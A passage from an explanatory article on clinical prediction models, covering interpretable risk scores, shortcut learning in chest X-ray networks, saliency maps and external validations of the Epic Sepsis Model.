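Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments, more than proofs, support the general link between noise and large Rashomon sets. When they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of decision trees that performed nearly as well as the best one rose on average.

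Complex models can still be useful under this theory, because noise depends on the data a model receives. Two patients may have identical laboratory results but different scans or nurse's notes. Adding those data makes the outcome less random and may give a complex model a real pattern to learn. The theorems alone don't establish how much of the uncertainty about a hospital patient is irreducible.

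Models in the same Rashomon set may also disagree about individual patients, so choosing between equally accurate models can change who receives treatment. A formula in Semenova's paper gives an upper limit on the average disagreement between the models' sets of predictions. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 13% of patients if the best model has an error rate of 5%, and 45% if its error rate is 30%. Rudin suggested to AIhub that researchers examine the whole set to see which variables matter in every good model and which matter only in some.

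### A score that fits on a card

Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin replies that the simple models he had in mind were linear formulas and decision trees that 1980s computers could not optimise. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. She argues that a short points score can match a black box in many applications if a computer chooses the points well.

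The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which intensive care doctors use, shows what a points score looks like. In its original form, it gives each of six organ systems up to four points, for a total between 0 and 24:

| Organ system and measurement | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: blood oxygen pressure (mmHg) divided by fraction of oxygen breathed in | under 400 | under 300 | under 200, on breathing support | under 100, on breathing support |
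| Blood: platelets, thousands per microlitre | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 |
| Liver: bilirubin, mg/dl | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12 or more |
| Circulation: average blood pressure, or drugs to raise it | under 70 mmHg | low dose | medium dose | high dose |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine, mg/dl, or low urine output | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | 5 or more |

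A patient with 90,000 platelets per microlitre, a creatinine of 2.5, a coma score of 14 and no other abnormality gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points. A doctor who doubts the total can check each part.

SOFA is not very accurate at predicting death. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, published in October 2026, reports an AUROC of 0.73 for death within 30 days, about 0.17 below models trained on hospital records. Those models used only the first six hours of data, while SOFA used 24 hours. But experts designed SOFA to describe organ failure and did not choose its points to predict death in these patients, so the result is not a fair test of Rudin's claim. According to the study, comparing the models with logistic regression on the same inputs is more informative.

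Routine blood tests can predict death better than SOFA's figure might suggest. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?* describes a logistic regression by Horne and colleagues that used common laboratory tests to predict death within 30 days. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, even though the researchers reduced every test result to one of five bands. This figure is not directly comparable with those from intensive care because the patients included outpatients.

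### Images, waveforms, text and foundation models

Rudin's argument is weakest where the answer is almost fully present in the data. She writes that a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and that very complex networks dominate such tasks. According to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, a 2025 viewpoint article, machine learning is also clearly better at classifying medical images and text, but no method is best for every table of clinical data. Better data is likely to improve models for such tables more than extra complexity would.

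Networks can also process a waveform or a series of measurements directly. In the study of surgical complications, the deep network processed patients' vital signs minute by minute, while the researchers had to reduce the same signals to summary statistics for the tree-based models.

Adding more types of data does not always improve predictions. In the October 2026 intensive care study, early radiology reports and electrocardiogram measurements did not measurably improve predictions of death. Rajkomar's team had doctors' notes from only one of the two hospital systems they studied, and they warned against judging the value of notes by comparing the two systems' results.

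Developers now also build foundation models, which learn general patterns from a large collection of records before being adapted to a particular prediction. The published code for *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) calls for computers with eight Nvidia A100 processors each. To show what such a model adds, researchers need to compare it with a well-tuned regression on the same patients and records. Showing only that it beats an old bedside score would leave the result ambiguous, as Google's headline comparison did in 2018.

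### Computing costs and human costs

Training can be very expensive. The preprint of Google's study, *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (2018), reports more than 201,000 hours of processor time for tuning the networks' settings. That would take one graphics processor 23 years, or a thousand working in parallel just over eight days. Google could shorten the search by paying for more processors, but a hospital with only a few could not have repeated it. Once trained, the networks took only a few milliseconds per patient.

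Computation can also replace human work. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a common estimate that preparing data takes 80% of the effort in a prediction project, and their method removed the need to select variables by hand for each task. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that interpretable models are much harder to train because developers have to check that the reasoning is correct. The computing itself may be quick, since she reports that software can now find accurate small decision trees in seconds or minutes.

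Both approaches still require checking the model at each hospital. Google's researchers trained separate networks for their two hospital systems and did not settle how best to move a model from one system to another. The 2022 essay points out that billing codes keep changing as hospitals and insurers compete over payments, so developers have to update and revalidate models regularly. It argues that hospitals will find a simple model easier to approve, but gives no figures for the staff time or money involved.

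Revising a model with clinicians may take the most time. Rudin's experience with New York's power engineers suggests that experts find faults faster when they can read a model, and critics add that computationally intensive training slows each round of corrections. A slow correction could harm patients if a hospital keeps using the faulty model in the meantime. Neither Rudin nor the essay compares how long simple and complex models take to correct, or counts patients harmed during a delay. A hospital could also switch off a faulty network immediately, however long its replacement took to train.

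## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the hospital

Deep networks have a clearer advantage on images than on tables of hospital records. Much of the research on chest X-rays uses ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software labelled each image for 14 findings by searching the radiologist's written report.

Networks trained on such collections often learn shortcuts. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so a network can score well by recognising a hospital's equipment or lettering instead of a disease. Testing the network on held-out images from the same source does not expose the problem, because the shortcut predicts the label in those images too.

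### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had tested neural networks for X-rays at hospitals outside the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they used 158,323 images from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Their model was DenseNet-121, an image-processing neural network with almost seven million weights. The table shows its AUROC for pneumonia.

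| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. Their performance also dropped in Indiana, but these smaller drops could be due to chance, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

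The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, far above its score at either hospital alone. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If one patient with pneumonia and one without it are picked at random from the pooled images, there is a nearly three-quarters chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. In those pairs, knowing the hospital is enough to rank the patients correctly. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

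The network could have used this rule only if the hospital was recognisable from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but clues were spread over the whole image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

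To test whether networks used this information, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
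| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best internal score had the worst external score, so a developer choosing among these five by their scores on held-out images would have picked that network. The Indiana scores are imprecise, but the gap between internal and external performance was statistically significant in every unbalanced set and absent in the balanced one.

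Training a network for a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients in all 6,254 test images. When the researchers looked through the images, they realised that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could also have used these differences as a shortcut for predicting it.

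### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech's team warned that a network might learn to recognise the drain and then miss the condition in patients arriving at an emergency department, who do not have a drain yet.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this pattern in a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as with or without a drain:

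| | All cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The overall figure mainly reflected patients already being treated, because 80% of the cases had a drain. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can kill but is usually harmless once treated.

The researchers did not test the network at a second hospital. Such a test might have missed the fault, because many hospitals use drains and the shortcut could work there too. Zech and colleagues likewise noted that a model using shortcuts that reflect common medical practice may perform well at other hospitals and still be of little use to doctors.

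Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subgroups in which a model may perform differently. Such differences need not involve a shortcut. A network for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98% of fractures overall, but only 90% of the subtle ones, a figure based on 38 fractures.

A shortcut can also look like demographic bias. Earlier studies found that networks detected pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the proportion of patients with chest drains also differed by sex. After the researchers balanced the test data for drains, the difference in performance between men and women was no longer statistically significant.

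### COVID-19 detectors and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). They combined 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients and taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 pre-pandemic images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, hoping that images from one region would offer fewer shortcuts.

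The networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own datasets. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUROCs were only 0.76 and 0.70, so using a single region had not solved the problem.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers edited images to test whether these features affected the predictions. When they swapped the markers on one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, but its odds fell by a factor of almost 300. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners of the image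 raised the predicted odds more than 600-fold, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

The networks had learned some real signs of disease. When the researchers trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as COVID-19 does, but it also altered the markers and borders. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

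The researchers also considered other explanations for the drop in accuracy. The drop persisted when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Accuracy fell at least as much for a smaller network and a logistic regression, which suggests that the data contributed more to the drop than the model's complexity did. But the regression used 1,024 features extracted by a deep network, so the comparison did not test an interpretable model.

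External validation can also miss this kind of fault. DeGrave's team found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network that relies on it will still appear to work. Shortcuts may therefore have contributed to the scores of 0.76 and 0.70.

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published COVID-19 networks, including COVID-Net, and found that their performance dropped steeply on external images and on images from a hospital. A clinical review of 500 saliency maps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue, including in one case where the network had correctly given a patient a 94% probability of COVID-19.

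These were laboratory findings, and none of the studies documents an injury to a patient. Zech's team simulated pneumonia screening with old images, the drain study used a public collection, and DeGrave's team audited networks it had trained itself. DeGrave said in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

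### Underspecification

Two networks can score the same on held-out images while relying on different features. For example, one might recognise cloudy lungs and the other a marker that appears only on sick patients' images. Both could score 0.95 at the hospital that supplied the data, but at a hospital that puts the marker on every image, the first would keep its score and the second would fall to 0.5. The training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally accurate models a developer gets, a problem researchers call underspecification. A distribution shift can turn disagreements among the models in a Rashomon set into differences in accuracy.

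The same instructions can produce different networks because training starts from random numbers and processes the images in random order. DeGrave said in the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that "there's a whole range of models" a developer could end up with. His team therefore trained and audited hundreds of networks instead of one.

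The November 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues shows that models with similar scores can behave differently. They used NIH images to train a DenseNet-121, which is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with one another. On held-out NIH patients, the DenseNet's average AUROC was 0.847 and the transformer's was 0.837. They also tested both models on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists had agreed on the labels for up to 12 findings.

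| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Flags, convolutional network | 19,862 | 480 | 1,160 |
| Flags, transformer | 20,214 | 679 | 1,502 |
| Wrong flags, convolutional network | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Wrong flags, transformer | 66% | 49% | 63% |

The transformer raised 2% more flags than the convolutional network at the NIH, but 41% more at Stanford and 29% more in Hanoi. The NIH totals did not predict these larger gaps, although the two networks already disagreed about some findings at the NIH, where the transformer flagged fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) more than three times as often. Because the study compared two different designs, it does not show how much random variation in training would matter by itself.

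### Why a threshold can fail when ranking survives

The networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new hospitals. The convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford had in common. Its average rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the ten findings that could be tested in Hanoi, probably because the radiologists' labels there were more accurate than the labels the software had extracted from NIH reports.

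But the researchers had chosen the thresholds using NIH images, and some of them worked badly at Stanford. The convolutional network therefore missed almost all the edema there, with a sensitivity of 0.008, even though its AUROC had fallen only from 0.91 to 0.83. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. The transformer detected no edema at all, but its sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 0.495 to 0.700.

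A small invented example shows how this can happen. A new hospital's equipment halves every score, and the threshold stays at 0.45:

| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of sick patients | 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Scores of healthy patients | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Sick patients above 0.45 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Pairs in the right order | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

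Applying the same increasing function to every score keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The function can still move all the sick patients' scores below the threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.225 restores the original sensitivity.

The difference in how common edema was (17% of Stanford images, 2% of NIH images) cannot by itself explain the failure, because sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition. Something about the images or the labels must also have differed. For example, the X-ray beam entered from the front in most of the Stanford images whose view was recorded, but from behind in most NIH images. The study did not determine which difference mattered.

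Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a local sample before using a network at a new hospital. This requires labelled cases from that hospital but no understanding of the network's weights. A simple risk score with a fixed cut-off could need the same adjustment.

### What saliency maps can reveal

DeGrave's team used saliency maps to find suspicious features across many images. Chapagai and colleagues tested a more demanding use, which was to tell whether a particular flag is wrong. Their main method was Grad-CAM, one of the most common ways to make such maps. For the convolutional network, it works as follows:

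1. By its last stage, the network has reduced the X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each holding 1,024 numbers called features.
2. For the finding in question, say edema, the software works out how much each feature raises the score. This is the feature's weight, w.
3. In each cell, it multiplies every feature A by its weight and adds up the results: M = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours the cells with high totals.

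Before the negative values are removed, the cells add up to

ΣM = 100(z − b),

where z is the network's raw score for edema and b is a constant. The map therefore spreads the score over the picture and is not a second opinion about it. If a network is confidently wrong, strong evidence for the wrong answer appears somewhere on the map, often in the chest.

The maps were poor at locating disease. Radiologists had outlined the affected area for 520 findings at Stanford. The map's highest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline for 88.8%. Results varied greatly by finding. The convolutional network's maps located 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (thickening of the lung's lining) in Hanoi.

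A map can miss the exact spot and still show that a network is looking in the wrong part of the image. To test this, the researchers calculated

E = (share of the map's highlighting inside the chest) ÷ (share of the image that the chest occupies).

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the highlighting, E is 1.6. If the highlighting is spread evenly across the image, E is 1. For the convolutional network, E was typically about 1.6 for both correct and wrong flags. The next table gives AUROCs for how well E and the network's confidence (a score's distance from the threshold) separated correct flags from wrong ones.

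| Site | Convolutional network: confidence | Convolutional network: map | Transformer: confidence | Transformer: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

The maps helped most with the convolutional network in Hanoi, where flags were more often correct when the maps focused on the chest. At the NIH, there was a slight pattern in the opposite direction. Because of this reversal, an error detector calibrated at the NIH performed worse in Hanoi with the maps (0.646) than without them (0.669). The reversal probably arose largely because the networks flagged a different mix of findings at each hospital.

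Recalibrating the detector with local labels did not reliably help it recognise wrong flags, but in some cases it helped with missed findings, raising the detector's score by 0.024 to 0.052. Two other ways of making maps, LIME and SHAP, gave similar results for flags. LIME hides parts of the image to see how the score changes, and SHAP compares the image with a set of reference images. The study tried only one way of summarising a map and involved no doctors, so it cannot show what a radiologist would notice.

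Confidence was the better guide to whether a flag was correct, but it helped only modestly. In Hanoi, showing only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags would have reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%.

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a saliency map is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They think an explanation should be a statement about what the model does that predicts its output and could be disproved by an experiment. They tested a published account of a network that estimates the risk from bowel cancer using microscope images. According to that account, well-organised tissue should lower the risk score, but the score rose when they moved the field of view to include healthy glands. DeGrave's marker swaps meet Schirris and Marcus's standard because they tested a specific claim about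 what the networks used.

### Looking for shortcuts before use

Developers can check the data for shortcuts before they train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each classify images by one technical property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A clean result applies only to the properties tested.

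Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest three ways to find subgroups on which a trained network performs poorly. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, although they may leave some out. They can also look through the network's errors, which is how the radiologist spotted the drains. Or software can sort the test images into groups with similar internal features and compare their error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of patients in a group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. A person still had to look at the images to see what each group had in common. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

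Searches based on recorded details such as age and sex cannot find a subgroup that nobody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that sorting images by a network's internal features can also miss subgroups. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so those features may no longer contain the technical difference that causes the errors. The paper proposes searching the spectral domain, which describes an image by its coarse and fine patterns.

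Other audits simulate new conditions. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built ModelAuditor, a program that uses a large language model to question developers about where they plan to use a network. Two copies of the language model then debate which changes to simulate, from a list of 22 that includes blur, rotation and image compression. The program measures how much each change worsens the network's performance and recommends ways to retrain it. An audit takes under ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 cents.

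When the program audited a prize-winning skin cancer network, modest changes in brightness reduced sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The network's AUROC also fell by more than 15% on real images from other sources. Kuhn and Buettner trained four chest X-ray networks on Stanford images and tested them on NIH images. Retraining the networks with the program's advice improved their AUROC on the NIH images more than a standard set of image alterations did.

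Kuhn and Buettner report that retraining recovered 15–25% of the performance lost across their three medical tasks. If a network's AUROC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, retraining would raise it to between 0.815 and 0.825. They also write that retraining recovered "most" of the loss, which does not fit those figures. They acknowledge that simulations can never cover every change and that hospitals still need to monitor networks in use. For example, blurring or rotating an X-ray leaves a chest drain in the image, so it would not reveal that a network depends on the drain.

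Newer models need similar checks. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that process both images and text, including some adapted for medicine, and finds that a model with good average accuracy can still perform very poorly on particular diagnoses. Because ChestX-ray14's labels are unreliable, the researchers repeated their main test on a pneumothorax dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

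## The Epic Sepsis Model: a proprietary score used in hundreds of hospitals

A network that recognises a collapsed lung by its chest drain relies on a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. The Epic Sepsis Model, a much simpler program, had a similar weakness. The health-records company Epic Systems developed the model to warn hospital staff about sepsis before they noticed it.

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, and its symptoms can resemble those of other conditions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's article *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that it contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals.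 Early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. To help, a warning therefore has to arrive before doctors would have acted anyway.

The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

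### Opacity through ownership

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, meaning that its training included a penalty to keep the weights small. Anyone with the formula could read those weights, as the pneumonia researchers in Pittsburgh could read theirs. The model was opaque because Epic owned it and did not publish it, so its failures are weak evidence about deep learning.

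Epic disputed that the model was secret. The company told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and the inputs (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). The 170 customers using the model in 2021 could therefore inspect it, but patients and outside researchers could not.

Evidence of the model's accuracy was also hard to check. In Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), Karandeep Singh, who led the first independent validation at the University of Michigan, objected that developers decide what goes into their confidential information sheets. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported his argument on Twitter that Epic needs extra scrutiny because it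 develops its own models and also controls the platform on which hospitals run other developers' models. However, when Singh's group tested Epic's Deterioration Index, another proprietary score, they found it as effective as the company claimed.

### The 2021 validation

Singh's team examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. These were the results at that threshold:

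| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. These were silent failures, since no alert appeared. Of the 6,971 alerts, only 12% were correct. The same figure follows from the sensitivity of 33%, the specificity of 83% and the share of hospitalisations with sepsis, 6.6%:

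PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.12

The first product is the share of all hospitalisations with a correct alert, and the second is the share with a false one. A patient picked at random had a 6.6% chance of sepsis, and an alert less than doubled that chance. Because sepsis is uncommon, even a much more sensitive model would have raised many false alarms. With a sensitivity of 80% and the same specificity, 25% of alerts would have been correct.

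Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and it could not have raised the AUROC.

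The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic described them as patients staff might otherwise have missed, but the researchers pointed out that they made up only 7% of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of these patients. The study used past records, so it could not show whether the alerts would have led to earlier treatment.

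### What counts as sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said billing practices differ between hospitals and that this method trained the model to predict only the sepsis that clinicians had recognised. His team used criteria closer to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the federal health insurer. He did not accuse Epic of analysing its data wrongly.

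Epic told *Contagion* that the Michigan approach counted more patients as possibly septic and so produced more false positives. The low alert threshold would explain extra false positives better than the definition of sepsis would, because counting more patients as septic turns some false alarms into correct ones.

The definition of sepsis can make a large difference to the model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The same scores for the same patients had an AUROC of 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, an international definition, and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

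### How a score can copy a doctor's suspicion

Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. This can make a late alert look like an early one:

1. A patient develops a fever, and a doctor suspects sepsis.
2. The doctor orders antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in sepsis.
3. The antibiotics appear in the record, and the patient's score rises above the threshold.
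4. An hour later, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with that time counts it as an early warning, although it told the doctor nothing new.

Suppose a patient's log-odds of sepsis are −3.5, a 3% risk, and an antibiotic order adds 1.5 (both numbers are invented). The predicted risk rises to 12%, although nothing about the patient's body has changed. Researchers call this label leakage. The sepsis model looked more useful than it was because it had information about patients' care, whereas the pneumonia models had no information about the care that protected asthma patients.

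Kamran and colleagues measured the effect at the University of Michigan in 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy several times, each time leaving out scores recorded after a particular point:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
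|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any sign of clinical recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row excludes scores recorded after an order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. With those scores excluded, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients. Press coverage often gave 0.53, a figure that appears in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) and excludes only scores recorded after a blood culture order.

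Copying probably explains only part of the decline, because a model has less information of every kind earlier in a stay. The records of patients with sepsis typically contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model depended partly on clinicians' actions.

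Studies at other hospitals found similar problems with timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits in Texas. The typical alert came just as sepsis began, and the model caught only 15% of cases within a six-hour window. A 2023 study found that version 1 of the model was more accurate at its highest thresholds than simple bedside scores such as SOFA, but missed more cases and gave later warnings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

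An administrator who read version 1's formula could have seen that antibiotics were an input and might have suspected leakage. But measuring the leakage's effect required comparing the times of scores and orders, which Kamran's team did using stored scores and hospital records. This method would work equally well on a deep network.

### Differences between hospitals

Version 1's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model performed worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, and where sepsis was more common, so it may have been least accurate in some of the hospitals that most needed a warning system. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish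 from other problems in very sick patients.

A later meta-analysis of external tests of several Epic models found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

### Version 2

In 2022 Epic released a new version that replaced the single weighted sum with boosted trees and used the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals could also retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. So the study did not prompt the project, although it may have influenced the result.

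Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it to local data. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they included.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
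|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Accuracy fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. Dutta's team found no drop under the Sepsis-3 definition after excluding scores recorded after orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but improved a measure that puts more weight on correct alerts, so that result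 is harder to interpret.

As with the chest X-ray networks, each hospital needs to choose a threshold from local results rather than copy another hospital's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the study. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but with more false alarms.

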